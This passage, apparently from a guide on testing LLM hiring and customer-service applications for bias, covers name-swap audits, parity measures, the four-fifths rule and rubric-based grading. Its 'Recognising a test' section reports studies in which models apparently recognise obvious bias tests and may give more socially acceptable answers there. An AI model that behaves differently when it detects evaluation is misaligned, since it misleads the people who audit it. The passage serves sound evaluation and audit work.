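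Paired-input tests disagree partly because models often don't infer a user's group from the cue meant to signal it. When Tonneau and colleagues had GPT-5.2 infer the user's race, it identified Black users in 99.3% of cases when given an explicit label, but in only 8.6% to 35.6% when given a name, depending on the name list. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 4.7% to 11.2% of names. Earlier conversations led to a correct guess less than 2% of the time.

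Identity cues also change other features of a prompt. OLMo 2 never inferred from African American English that a user was Black, yet its answers differed more between that dialect and standard English than any other model's did. It was apparently responding to the phrasing. This could still harm people who write that way, but a filter that removes names and racial labels would not fix it.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues across seven models and found that the answers were highly correlated overall. This is compatible with Tonneau and colleagues' results, because Tonneau and colleagues correlated changes from a baseline, while Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves. If some questions nearly always get a yes and others nearly always a no, the answers will correlate strongly under any cue. Weeber and colleagues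 also didn't test dialect, which agreed least with the other cues in Tonneau and colleagues' study. The two studies reached similar practical conclusions, since Weeber and colleagues found that changing the cue could change whether a difference between groups appeared. They also found that more explicit cues tended to produce more bias.

Before relying on a set of cues, a tester can check how well a model identifies the intended group from them. Keita and colleagues had four models do this for a sample of their CVs, which signalled group through names, affiliations and languages. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions correctly at least 98.5% of the time, but the white versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. Comparing "Black" and "white" CVs may therefore be closer to comparing a CV that signals a group with one that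 doesn't.

CVs without names can still contain cues to race. Karvonen and Marks removed names from the CVs and added membership of a college alumni group. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. A college can signal much besides race, but the gap shrank when the researchers neutralised the part of the models' internal activity that tracked race, which they had located using unrelated texts. This suggests that race was at least part of the reason for the gap.

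### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Lukk tested whether the form of the answer could explain the contradictory audits. Fourteen models assessed requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, carrying names that signalled race and gender. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, they scored Black applicants 0.09 points higher than white ones, with smaller advantages for Hispanic and Asian applicants. When they ranked several requests side by side, they placed Asian applicants 0.067 positions lower than white applicants, and Black applicants did about as well as white ones. These effects are small, but an auditor could report bias in favour of minorities or against them, depending on the task.

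Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In the main tests, they combined 12 base profiles in each field with 40 names and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four applicants. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, for example, the selection rates of Black and white applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points.

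Part of the disagreement may arise because Vohra and Ravikiran allowed tied rankings. A model that has to put identical applications in order must choose arbitrarily, and it could easily follow the order in which they appear. Even with ties allowed and applications of varying quality, being listed first gained an applicant 0.11 positions. This was 0.094 standard deviations (a unit based on how much the rankings vary), compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The difference is too uncertain to say that position mattered more, but position mattered at least about as much.

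A tester who always lists the man's CV first could mistake an effect of position for an effect of gender. Rotating the order so that every group appears equally often in each position prevents this. If the real application ranks applicants in batches, the effect of position is itself a fault, because people could lose interviews for applying a day later.

### Recognising a test

A model might behave differently when its input looks like a bias test, such as four CVs that are identical except for the names. In one of Lukk's tasks, models divided $10,000 among several applicants. When the requests differed only in the names, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the requests also described different situations, which made the racial comparison less obvious, it did so only 2% of the time. The average gap between white applicants and other groups rose from $36 to $121.

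Lukk offers several explanations. The models may have recognised the test and given a socially acceptable answer, or they may have learned from similar tests in their training data. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) argues for the simpler explanation that test-like prompts resemble bias tests seen in training, which doesn't assume that a model is aware of being tested. The equal split may also be the right answer, since the applicants' needs were the same.

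Lukk tried to show that the behaviour was specific to race and gender by comparing it with requests that differed only in the cause of the hardship. Models almost never treated these requests equally, but whether someone lost a job through layoffs or drinking might reasonably affect the decision. Vohra and Ravikiran used a better control, applications that were identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood. The models tied all of these, just as they tied all the applications that differed only in race. Equal treatment of otherwise identical applications is therefore not good evidence that a model has a hidden preference.

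The models usually recognised the obvious tests. In a new session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its earlier request and asked what the request was for. When given a list of possible purposes, the models called 100% of the obvious comparisons fairness tests. They also chose this answer for 70% of the disguised comparisons, but the list had given them the idea, since they chose it for 74% of similar requests with no demographic comparison. Without a list, they described 89% of the obvious comparisons as fairness or bias tests, but only 2% of the disguised ones.

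Other measurements of test recognition have similar problems. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that a question that detects recognition well in one model can do little better than chance in another. The results also depend on which model produced the ordinary conversations used for comparison.

None of this establishes how much recognition changes a model's decisions. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, the obvious comparisons were both recognisable and identical in content, so the two explanations can't be separated. Disguising the comparison is still safer. A tester can do this by varying the quality and content of the applications while assigning each one to every group equally often, which keeps the group averages comparable.

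### Checking that the test can find a gap

To check whether their test could have found a gap, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps of known size in the triage rankings and then measured them with their usual method. These are the results in standard deviations:

| Planted gap | Measured gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
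| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The test clearly detected the two larger gaps. Its estimates of the smaller gaps were close to the planted values, but the intervals included zero, so a real audit would have reported no finding for them. The disputed ranking effect that Lukk reported is only about 0.06 on this scale. The planted gaps therefore show that the test would have detected a large bias, but not that it would have detected one that small.

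The researchers used equivalence bounds, which give the largest gap still compatible with the data. They set their limits in advance from Lukk's results, at 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants', and the upper end of the 90% interval was 0.084. That is just below 0.090, so the data exclude an advantage as large as Lukk's. A smaller advantage remains plausible, and the lending data showed one of about the same size.

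The first set of hiring rankings was too small to exclude a penalty of 0.067 positions. The researchers disclosed that they collected 600 more groups of four applicants after seeing this result. The added data lowered the bound on the penalty to 0.052 positions. In lending and triage, the rankings were too imprecise to detect or exclude a penalty of 0.067 positions.

### One wording or many

Vohra and Ravikiran also ran part of the hiring test with reworded instructions. A mistake in how they had matched names to applications made one rewording seem to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points relative to white applicants, several times the size of any racial gap in their main hiring results.

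It is easy to assign names to CVs unevenly by mistake. Suppose a tester has four CVs and alternates between a Black-sounding name and a white-sounding name. Because four is a multiple of two, the first and third CVs will get the Black-sounding name on every pass through the pile. If those two CVs are weaker, the result will look like racial bias. Something similar happened in this part of the study. Under the original wording, applications with Black-sounding names had an average rating of 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those with white-sounding names. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect of rewording shrank from −0.32 to −0.01. A second run, with names balanced across the applications, confirmed this.

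Wording affects some measures of bias. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) tested whether eight models agreed with 200 stereotyped statements. Across five equivalent versions of the question, the models changed their answer to 17.1% of the statements at least once. Some answers would have changed anyway, so the researchers also compared three wordings with three runs of the same wording. Answers changed in 10.5% of cases with different wordings and 6.3% with identical ones, so more than half of the instability in this comparison would have appeared without rewording.

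These findings are compatible with Vohra and Ravikiran's. A new wording can make a model more lenient towards everyone, which changes many answers but not the gap between groups. BiAxisBias measures how often a model agrees with stereotypes, not how differently it treats two applicants.

Gan and colleagues also calculated how best to spend a fixed number of requests. They used 360 templates, which differed in wording, task, tone and the role given to the model, and took each model's average over all of them as the reference. They then simulated audits with only 200 responses per model:

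| How the audit used its 200 responses | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One template for all 200 statements | 10.63 |
| Random combinations of template and statement | 1.86 |
| Statements spread evenly over 18 types of template | 1.75 |

Spreading the responses across templates reduced the error by more than 80%, at no extra cost. Careful balancing gave only slightly better scores than random selection, but random selection ranked the models slightly better. Using one template put two models in the wrong order 20.6% of the time, compared with 4.8% for random selection.

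However, the error is measured against an average over the researchers' own templates, with equal weights that don't reflect how often people use each kind. A broad average makes sense for assessing a model in general. But if a screening assistant uses the same instructions for every applicant, the result under those instructions is the one that matters. Averaging it with results from hundreds of prompts the assistant will never receive would make the test less accurate.

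### Why recent models show smaller gaps

Vohra and Ravikiran's results look reassuring compared with the 12-point gaps from 2025. Newer models may be less biased, but minimal prompts may also hide the bias, or names may be too weak a cue to reveal it.

The best evidence that models have changed comes from *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), in which Gao, Jiang and Yan ran the same test on 14 models released between 2023 and 2026, using 24,024 pairs of applicants for each. GPT-3.5 favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026. Since the test stayed the same, the models must account for the difference. But GPT-3.5 was the only model from 2023, and bias did not decline steadily after it. The largest racial gap in the study, in favour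 of Black-sounding names, came from Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024.

Newer models still show some of these preferences. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from five providers decide how much to invest in start-ups. Although the pitches were identical, the models gave more money to founders from elite universities in every run between September 2025 and October 2026, including runs with newly released models. This preference is not the same as racial bias, because some investors would defend it.

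Minimal prompts remain a plausible explanation for why Vohra and Ravikiran found little bias. Their prompts named no employer, set no strict selection rule and asked only for a number, so they resemble the simple setting in which Karvonen and Marks also found little bias. But a fuller setup does not always increase the gap. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned on reasoning in two models, the rating advantage for Black applicants fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points.

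Names that only weakly signal race can't explain Karvonen and Marks's results, since the same names produced large gaps once the prompt included company details. Such names could help explain the newer results, though. Vohra and Ravikiran did not check how often their models connected the names with a race, and Tonneau and colleagues' figures suggest that the models may not have done so very often.

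A single experiment could separate the explanations by testing the same CVs in all eight combinations of older or newer models, minimal or realistic prompts, and names alone or stronger cues. If newer models are less biased, their gaps should be smaller than the older models' with every prompt and cue. If minimal prompts hide bias, a gap should appear in the newer models when the tester adds company details without changing the names. If names alone are too weak a cue, a stronger one should reveal a gap even with a minimal prompt. More than one of these results could occur. The older models would need to be ones that anyone can download, since providers retire the others.

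Such an experiment has to be large because it compares gaps with each other. If two gaps are independent and each has a standard error of *s*, the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × *s*. To measure the difference as precisely as a single gap, the tester needs twice as many pairs in each combination.

None of these studies tested the newest models in this way. The possibility that tests with minimal prompts miss bias probably matters most to builders, because every real application adds its own context.

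### What a builder should vary

A company can test its own screening assistant without settling the general question. The test should keep everything that applies to all applicants exactly as it will be in use, including the system prompt, company description, selection rule and answer format. If the assistant will rank applicants in groups, the company should also test it on groups, not just on one applicant at a time.

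The test should vary what will differ between applicants, including the job, the strength of the CV, the order of the applicants and the cues to their group. It should use cues that real applicants provide, such as names, colleges, memberships and writing style. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue separately. An average could be close to zero when one cue helps women and another harms them.

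Before accepting a finding of no difference, the tester can check whether the test would detect a known difference. To check the statistics, they can take a copy of the results, change "interview" to "reject" for a few per cent of the women, and see whether the analysis detects the change. To check the application as well, they can remove a year of relevant experience from the women's CVs and run the test again. If the decisions don't change, either the assistant ignores that year of experience or the test is too insensitive to detect its effect. In both cases, the original finding needs a closer look.

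## Comparing error rates between groups on cases with known answers

Paired-input tests can miss faults in how the assistant handles real differences between applicants. For example, the assistant might misread foreign qualifications and turn away capable immigrants regardless of the name on the CV. A tester can find errors like this by running a parity test on realistic cases with known correct decisions.

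### Assembling the cases

Each case represents one decision. For the screening assistant, a case contains a CV, a job description and anything else the assistant would receive in use. The tester also needs to know which group the applicant belongs to and whether the applicant was qualified. If the assistant writes a summary of each applicant, the tester needs a fixed way to turn that summary into a decision.

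IMDA points out that a builder can often reuse the cases from an ordinary accuracy test. But those cases may include too few people from some groups, or too few qualified people within a group. If the cases include only six qualified women, one extra rejection lowers their acceptance rate by about 17 percentage points.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the test set has 500 applicants from each of two groups. Group A has 200 qualified and 300 unqualified applicants, and group B has 100 qualified and 400 unqualified. In both groups, the assistant accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

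A confusion matrix sorts these decisions into four kinds. "Positive" means that the assistant accepted the applicant, and "true" means that it was right.

| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): qualified, accepted | 160 | 80 |
| False negatives (FN): qualified, rejected | 40 | 20 |
| False positives (FP): unqualified, accepted | 30 | 40 |
| True negatives (TN): unqualified, rejected | 270 | 360 |

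The usual parity measures are all ratios of these counts:

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all applicants | 38% | 24% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 84% | 67% |

The assistant accepts the same share of qualified applicants from each group, and the same share of unqualified applicants. Yet group B has a much lower selection rate, and its accepted applicants are twice as likely to be unqualified (33% against 16%). Group B does better on other measures. Among rejected applicants, 13% of group A were qualified, compared with 5% of group B, so group A seems to lose more qualified applicants. Overall accuracy is 86% for group A and 88% for group B, because the assistant is better at rejecting unqualified applicants than at accepting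 qualified ones, and a larger share of group B is unqualified.

If the tester enlarges group B by adding 100 qualified applicants, its true and false positive rates stay at 80% and 10%, but its precision rises from 67% to 80% and its selection rate from 24% to 33%. Precision and selection rates are therefore only meaningful if the test set has the same mix of applicants as real life, or if the tester weights the cases to match it.

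### The four-fifths rule

Group B's selection rate is 0.63 times group A's, so the assistant fails the four-fifths rule. Under the version of the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from the Department of Labor's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) and covers race, sex and ethnicity. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US laws against job discrimination, issued a technical note, *Title VII and AI* (2023), on assessing adverse impact in selection tools that use AI.

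The ratio is easy to calculate from ordinary hiring records because it doesn't depend on who was qualified. For the same reason, a more accurate assistant can have a lower ratio. An assistant that accepted every qualified applicant and nobody else would have selection rates of 40% and 20%, a ratio of 0.50. A low ratio is a reason to investigate why the groups' results differ, and especially whether the criteria are relevant to the job. The guidelines explain how an employer can demonstrate that they are.

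The rule may not remain in federal guidance for long. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines are based on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main US law against discrimination at work. The Justice Department said the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the final rule was due in November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027. Other agencies could still apply the guidelines.

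Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) explains that employers would still be open to claims over neutral policies that disproportionately harm one group. Experts quoted in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (2026) advised employers to keep analysing adverse impact.

### Why the measures conflict

The conflict in the example isn't a peculiarity of the numbers. Let *p* be the share of a group's applicants who are qualified, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. Among *N* applicants there are *N* × *p* × TPR true positives and *N* × (1 − *p*) × FPR false positives. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an accepted applicant is qualified:

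precision / (1 − precision) = *p* / (1 − *p*) × TPR / FPR

The odds among accepted applicants equal the odds among all applicants multiplied by a factor that depends only on the error rates. In the example, the factor is 80% / 10% = 8. Group A starts with odds of 2 to 3 and ends with 16 to 3, which is a precision of 84%. Group B starts with 1 to 4 and ends with 2 to 1, a precision of 67%.

If an assistant has the same error rates for both groups, its precision can be equal across them only if both have the same share of qualified applicants. The main exception is an assistant that never accepts an unqualified applicant, since its precision is 100% in every group.

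Selection rates conflict with equal error rates for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR, so when the error rates are equal, the gap between the groups is:

(*p* for A − *p* for B) × (TPR − FPR) = 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14

This is the 14-point gap between 38% and 24%. It disappears only if the groups have equal shares of qualified applicants, or if the assistant is useless because it accepts unqualified applicants as readily as qualified ones.

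*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a rearranged form of the precision formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Among the 6,150 defendants studied in Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With rates that far apart, an imperfect tool with equal precision has to have unequal error rates, so both findings can be true.

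Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. They considered three conditions:

- Scores are accurate within each group, so that among people given a 70% chance of success, about 70% succeed.
- People who succeed have the same average score in both groups.
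- People who do not succeed have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal success rates. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone produces the scores, so replacing the assistant with human recruiters would not avoid the problem.

### Allowing small differences

Few employers need the measures to match exactly. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) calculated that if precision and the two error rates may each differ between groups by up to 5 percentage points, many combinations become possible, even when the groups' shares of qualified people differ by almost 20 points.

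For example, if the screening assistant accepted only 20 of group B's unqualified applicants instead of 40, the group's false positive rate would fall to 5% and its precision would rise to 80%. The two groups' true positive rates would still match, and group B's other two measures would be within 5 percentage points of group A's. But unqualified applicants from group A would be twice as likely to get an interview as those from group B. The ratio of selection rates, which was not one of the three measures, would fall from 0.63 to 0.53.

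It may also be hard to build an assistant that achieves such a combination. Bell and colleagues searched five real datasets for a fair selection of people, using an optimiser that knew everyone's true outcome. When it succeeded, it showed that a fair selection existed, but an assistant would have to find one from CVs alone. The optimiser also sometimes failed. For one Ukrainian school exam, where the outcome rates of rural and urban pupils differed by 18 percentage points, no selection of any size met all the limits without losing precision. Combining characteristics such as race and sex makes the task harder, because the largest difference between the resulting smaller groups is at least as big as the difference between the original groups.

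### Choosing a measure

IMDA advises builders to choose a measure by asking which error matters more and whether a person will review the decisions.

If the main concern is missing qualified people, the tester can compare true positive rates. This comparison ignores how many unqualified people the assistant accepts, so IMDA considers it safer when a person checks the recommendations. Without such a check, IMDA suggests comparing precision, because the company must be able to rely on each acceptance. If accepting the wrong person is the more serious error, as it could be for a job with access to dangerous equipment, the tester can compare false positive rates. Comparing both true and false positive rates is more thorough, but it makes the test harder to pass. If the company wants to know whether interviews are distributed proportionately, regardless of the labels, it can compare selection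 rates.

Human review can catch errors only in the cases the reviewer sees. A recruiter who reads only the accepted CVs can remove the 70 unqualified applicants but will never see the 60 qualified people the assistant rejected. It therefore makes sense to compare true positive rates whether or not a person reviews the results, and to give the reviewer a sample of the rejections.

Testers also need to be careful when using equal precision as a pass criterion. In the example, precision differs by 17 points between the groups even though the assistant treats equally qualified people alike. To raise group B's precision to 84% without rejecting more of its qualified applicants, the assistant could accept only 15 of the 400 unqualified ones, a false positive rate of 3.75%. Better information about group B's applicants might make this possible. A stricter cut-off for group B alone would probably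 also reject some qualified people, and it would show up as unequal treatment in a paired-input test.

Chouldechova describes the choice as deciding which measure to leave unequal, and suggests that it should be precision in at least some cases. The alternatives can mean rejecting many more qualified applicants. For example, to equalize precision and false positive rates without changing its decisions about group B, the company would have to accept only 60 of group A's 200 qualified applicants, down from 160.

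False positive rates have a different weakness, which *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains using decisions to detain defendants. A group's rate falls if the group gains more people who do not reoffend while the number wrongly detained stays the same. Similarly, if a job advert attracts another 400 plainly unsuitable people from group B and the hiring assistant rejects them all, group B's false positive rate halves to 5%, although nobody else's result has changed. To guard against this, a tester can also compare the groups on borderline cases alone.

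### Where the correct answers come from

All of these measures except the selection rate depend on the labels. Suppose that 150 of group B's 500 applicants were qualified, but the managers who supplied the labels recognised only 100 of them. The assistant accepts 80 of those 100. It accepts only 5 of the 50 overlooked applicants, because it treats them like everyone else labelled "unqualified". The test will show a true positive rate of 80%, equal to group A's, but the real rate is 85 out of 150, or 57%. A larger test set with the same kind of labels would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

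Records of what happened later can be biased too. The COMPAS data include only the offences authorities detected, and Chouldechova notes that US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If offenders in one group are more likely to get caught, comparisons of error rates may mislead. Employers have a similar gap in their records, since they can see how the people they hired performed but not how the people they rejected would have.

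In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) used employers' decisions as labels. They work for Eightfold, which sells recruitment software, and they compared its Match Score model with nine language models on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. Candidates counted as successful if, for example, they got an on-site interview or a job offer. Given one successful and one unsuccessful candidate, Match Score would rank the successful one higher about 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best language models.

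This shows that Match Score was better at predicting what employers did. Its training on hiring data gave it an advantage at that task, and employers' choices may not have been right. If the employers had seen Match Scores when they decided, the scores would also have influenced the labels.

An alternative is to construct cases with a clear right answer. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, did this with 186 real job descriptions. They listed each job's required and preferred qualifications and had a language model write a CV that met exactly the required ones. They then removed one to three required qualifications to make a weaker CV, or added one to three preferred ones to make a stronger one. The better candidate in each pair has all the other's qualifications and at least one more, so labelling the pair doesn't require past hiring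 decisions.

The screening models could choose either candidate or neither. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96% of pairs overall. When the candidates differed by only one qualification, it did so in 87% to 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the CVs. For most of the nine models, the usual mistake was to choose neither. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

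The method avoids biased hiring records, but it covers only easy comparisons. Recruiters often have to choose between someone with more experience and someone with a better degree, so neither candidate has everything the other has. The results were also somewhat optimistic, since the models' scores fell by an average of 9 percentage points when the researchers started from real, anonymised CVs. A company could use constructed pairs as a first check and, for harder cases, have several people independently label a sample of real CVs against written criteria.

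### Missing group data and small groups

A company can't run a parity test if it doesn't know who belongs to which group. Eightfold's data covered candidates who had stated their race or gender, and they may differ from candidates who prefer not to say.

US employers may soon have less reason to collect this information. Besides the plan to rescind the guidelines, the EEOC voted in July 2026 to propose ending the annual workforce reports it has required since 1966. Companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50 must file these reports (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The reports cover employees, so they could not provide the group data for a test on applicants, but a company that stops collecting this data on employees may also stop collecting it on applicants.

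Some testers might guess each person's group from their name. Wrong guesses mix the groups and make a gap look smaller. In the running example, if the tester misclassifies a random 20% of each group, the measured selection rates become 35.2% and 26.8%. The ratio rises from 0.63 to 0.76, and with slightly more errors the assistant would appear to pass the four-fifths rule. When group data are missing, IMDA recommends paired inputs instead.

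Small groups also make error rates imprecise. If a subgroup contains ten qualified people and the assistant accepts eight, the true positive rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. In Eightfold's study, GPT-4o's lowest ratio between racial groups was 0.774, with a margin of error of 0.071, so the true value could easily have been above or below 0.8.

Looking for the lowest ratio among many subgroups makes false alarms more likely. Anzenberg and colleagues combined race and gender into 14 subgroups. If each of 14 subgroups had 100 people and a true selection rate of 50%, chance alone would typically produce a lowest rate of around 41% and a highest of around 59%. The ratio would be about 0.7, so an unbiased assistant would usually fail the four-fifths rule. A tester can collect more cases from the subgroup that looks worst and see whether the gap remains.

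### Passing one test and failing the other

Eightfold's study shows how an application could pass a name-swap test and fail a parity test. Its software removed names, locations and other personal details before passing the CVs to the language models, so changing a name could not have changed a score. When the researchers counted scores above the median as selections, the nine models' lowest ratios of selection rates between racial groups ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, and only one model reached 0.8.

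These ratios are calculated without the labels, so they don't show whether the models made more mistakes about some groups. The groups may have differed in relevant experience, or other cues in the CVs may have affected the models' outputs. But Match Score predicted the labels better, and its lowest racial ratio was 0.96. This suggests that such large gaps were not necessary for accuracy, at least as measured by the labels.

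Castleman and colleagues found the reverse. When one candidate was clearly better, the models made mistakes in favour of each race and gender at similar rates, so comparing error rates showed little bias. The researchers then gave the models pairs of equally qualified candidates, with an award or membership signalling each one's race and gender. The correct response was to choose neither, but the models preferred white men 14% of the time, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups.

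A parity test therefore needs many close decisions, as a paired-input test does. A test made up mostly of obvious acceptances and rejections could miss this kind of bias.

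## Grading open-ended outputs against desired outcomes

Errors are easy to count when an application answers yes or no. Many applications instead produce summaries, advice or replies to customers, which a tester can't compare with a one-word label. Ten good replies to the same question may share hardly any wording, so the builder has to state what every good reply must contain or avoid, and then choose a grader that can check it. The grader may be a fixed rule, a person or another language model.

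### Writing criteria from real outputs

Builders can rarely write complete criteria in advance, because they work out what they want from an application, and change their criteria, while reading its outputs. Shankar and colleagues named this problem criteria drift in 2024. Someone grading replies about refunds, for example, may not think to ban invented discounts until one appears in a reply.

More recent methods start from outputs that people have already judged. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool that looks for features that outputs with the same score share and that distinguish them from outputs with other scores. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) starts from experts' comments on particular passages. A language model tries to reproduce the comments using a draft rubric, or list of grading criteria. It then revises criteria that were too broad or unclear, adds missing ones,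 and tries again.

A builder can do much the same by hand. Staff who know the subject read a few dozen outputs from a pilot, mark the bad ones and write down why. The reasons that recur become criteria. Two people then grade a fresh batch separately, and any criterion they often disagree about needs rewording. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study in which a language model drafted the criteria and experts refined them once. Human raters agreed with each other significantly more when they shared the resulting rubric.

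People's standards can also change after the criteria are finished. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves, and the researchers fitted a language-model grader to the first wave's ratings. The rating of an unchanged human-written idea rose by 0.44 points between waves, so the 0.29-point rise in scores for AI-written ideas may not mean the ideas had improved. A builder can check for this drift by including some old answers in each new round of grading.

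### One refund question

IMDA gives an example of a shop's refund terms that can serve as a test case. A customer asks whether they can get their money back for wireless headphones they bought last week. The correct answer contains five claims:

- The customer can get a refund.
- They must return the headphones within 14 days.
- They pay for the return shipping.
- The refund is for the full amount.
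- The shop processes it within 5 to 7 business days of receiving the headphones.

Suppose the application replies that the customer can get a full refund by returning the headphones within 14 days, and that the shop will email a prepaid shipping label. That reply makes four claims, three of them correct, so its precision is 75%. It includes three of the five expected claims, so its completeness, also called recall, is 60%.

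These percentages treat every claim as equally important. Leaving out the processing time is a small omission, but a false promise of free shipping could cost the customer money. A short rubric can take this into account:

| Criterion | Effect on the grade |
|---|---|
| The reply offers a full refund if the customer returns the headphones within 14 days | Required |
| The reply tells the customer that they pay for return shipping | Required |
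| The reply makes no promise that is missing from the policy | Required, with no failures allowed anywhere in the test |
| The reply gives the processing time | Recorded, but not needed to pass |

The example reply fails the second and third criteria. Each criterion is a yes-or-no question, because two graders are more likely to agree on a yes or no than on a score out of ten.

The tester can also use the rubric to test for bias by asking the same question in formal English, in a second-language speaker's English and in Malay, and comparing the pass rates. The replies may be worded differently, but every customer needs the same facts.

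Some questions fall outside the application's scope, such as IMDA's example of asking a retail chatbot whether parents should be held responsible for their child's crimes. The chatbot should decline to answer and tell the customer what it can help with, so a reply that offers an opinion fails the rubric. Questions close to the boundary are usually better tests. IMDA suggests asking a flight-booking application to cancel someone else's ticket, which sounds like an ordinary request but which the application shouldn't carry out.

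A question can also be within the remit but have no answer in the application's documents. KnowOrNot, a free tool from Singapore's government technology agency GovTech, creates such cases by removing facts from the documents one at a time, then checks whether the model still tries to answer. For the shop, the desired outcome might be a reply that says the chatbot doesn't have the answer and offers to pass the question to a member of staff. The test set also needs plenty of answerable questions, because a chatbot that declined everything would pass all of these cases.

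### Choosing cases and a pass mark

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 test cases for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with experts helping to write them. The cases should cover common questions and those where a mistake would have serious consequences. A language model can generate more questions from the company's documents, but these will tend to follow the documents' topics and vocabulary, so the builder should also include real customers' messages.

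Besides the overall pass mark, which the builder sets before testing, IMDA recommends a "hard gate" for severe failures, a limit that applies however good the average is. Litmus, GovTech's testing service for government chatbots, has 1,600 prompts and by default requires safe responses to 95% of them. A single piece of harmful specialised advice requires investigation, whatever the overall score.

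An overall pass mark can also hide a failure that affects one group. If the shop tests 200 questions and requires 95%, it can accept ten failures. All ten could be among 20 questions written in Malay, so half of the Malay questions would have received a bad reply. A separate pass mark for each important group prevents this.

### Comparing graders

A fixed rule is the cheapest grader and always gives the same result for the same output. It works well when the desired output has a fixed form, such as a standard message declining to answer. It works badly for the refund question, because a rule looking for "14 days" would reject a reply that says "two weeks".

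Another option is to compare each output with a reference answer. Some common measures count shared words, so they penalise a correct paraphrase. They can also give a wrong answer a high score. If the correct answer is that the customer pays for shipping, a reply saying that the customer does *not* pay can still score well because it differs by only a word or two. Model-based measures compare meanings, so they handle paraphrases better, but their scores are harder to interpret.

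Human raters can notice problems the rubric doesn't cover, but they are slow and expensive, and they don't always agree. A language model can apply a rubric to thousands of outputs. IMDA warns that model graders may give inconsistent results or favour longer answers, and recommends that experts check a sample of the grades.

Builders can combine these methods. GPT-Legal, a tool from the Singapore Academy of Law and IMDA, summarises court judgments. Its developers checked the legal phrasing by measuring word overlap, and used an automated method to compare each sentence's meaning with the judgment. People then read summaries to find subtler errors.

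### When the grader changes its mind

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested how consistently two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, chose the better of two answers. Across 29 tasks, each model compared each pair of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict on that pair. The figure was above 20% for more than a quarter of the tasks, and the two models' majority verdicts matched on only 22 of the 29.

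Yagubyan then reworded the grading prompt without changing its meaning. Across ten questions and two graders, the preferred answer changed in 5 of 20 cases. Each result was a majority over 20 runs, so random variation probably doesn't explain all five changes. But with only 20 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

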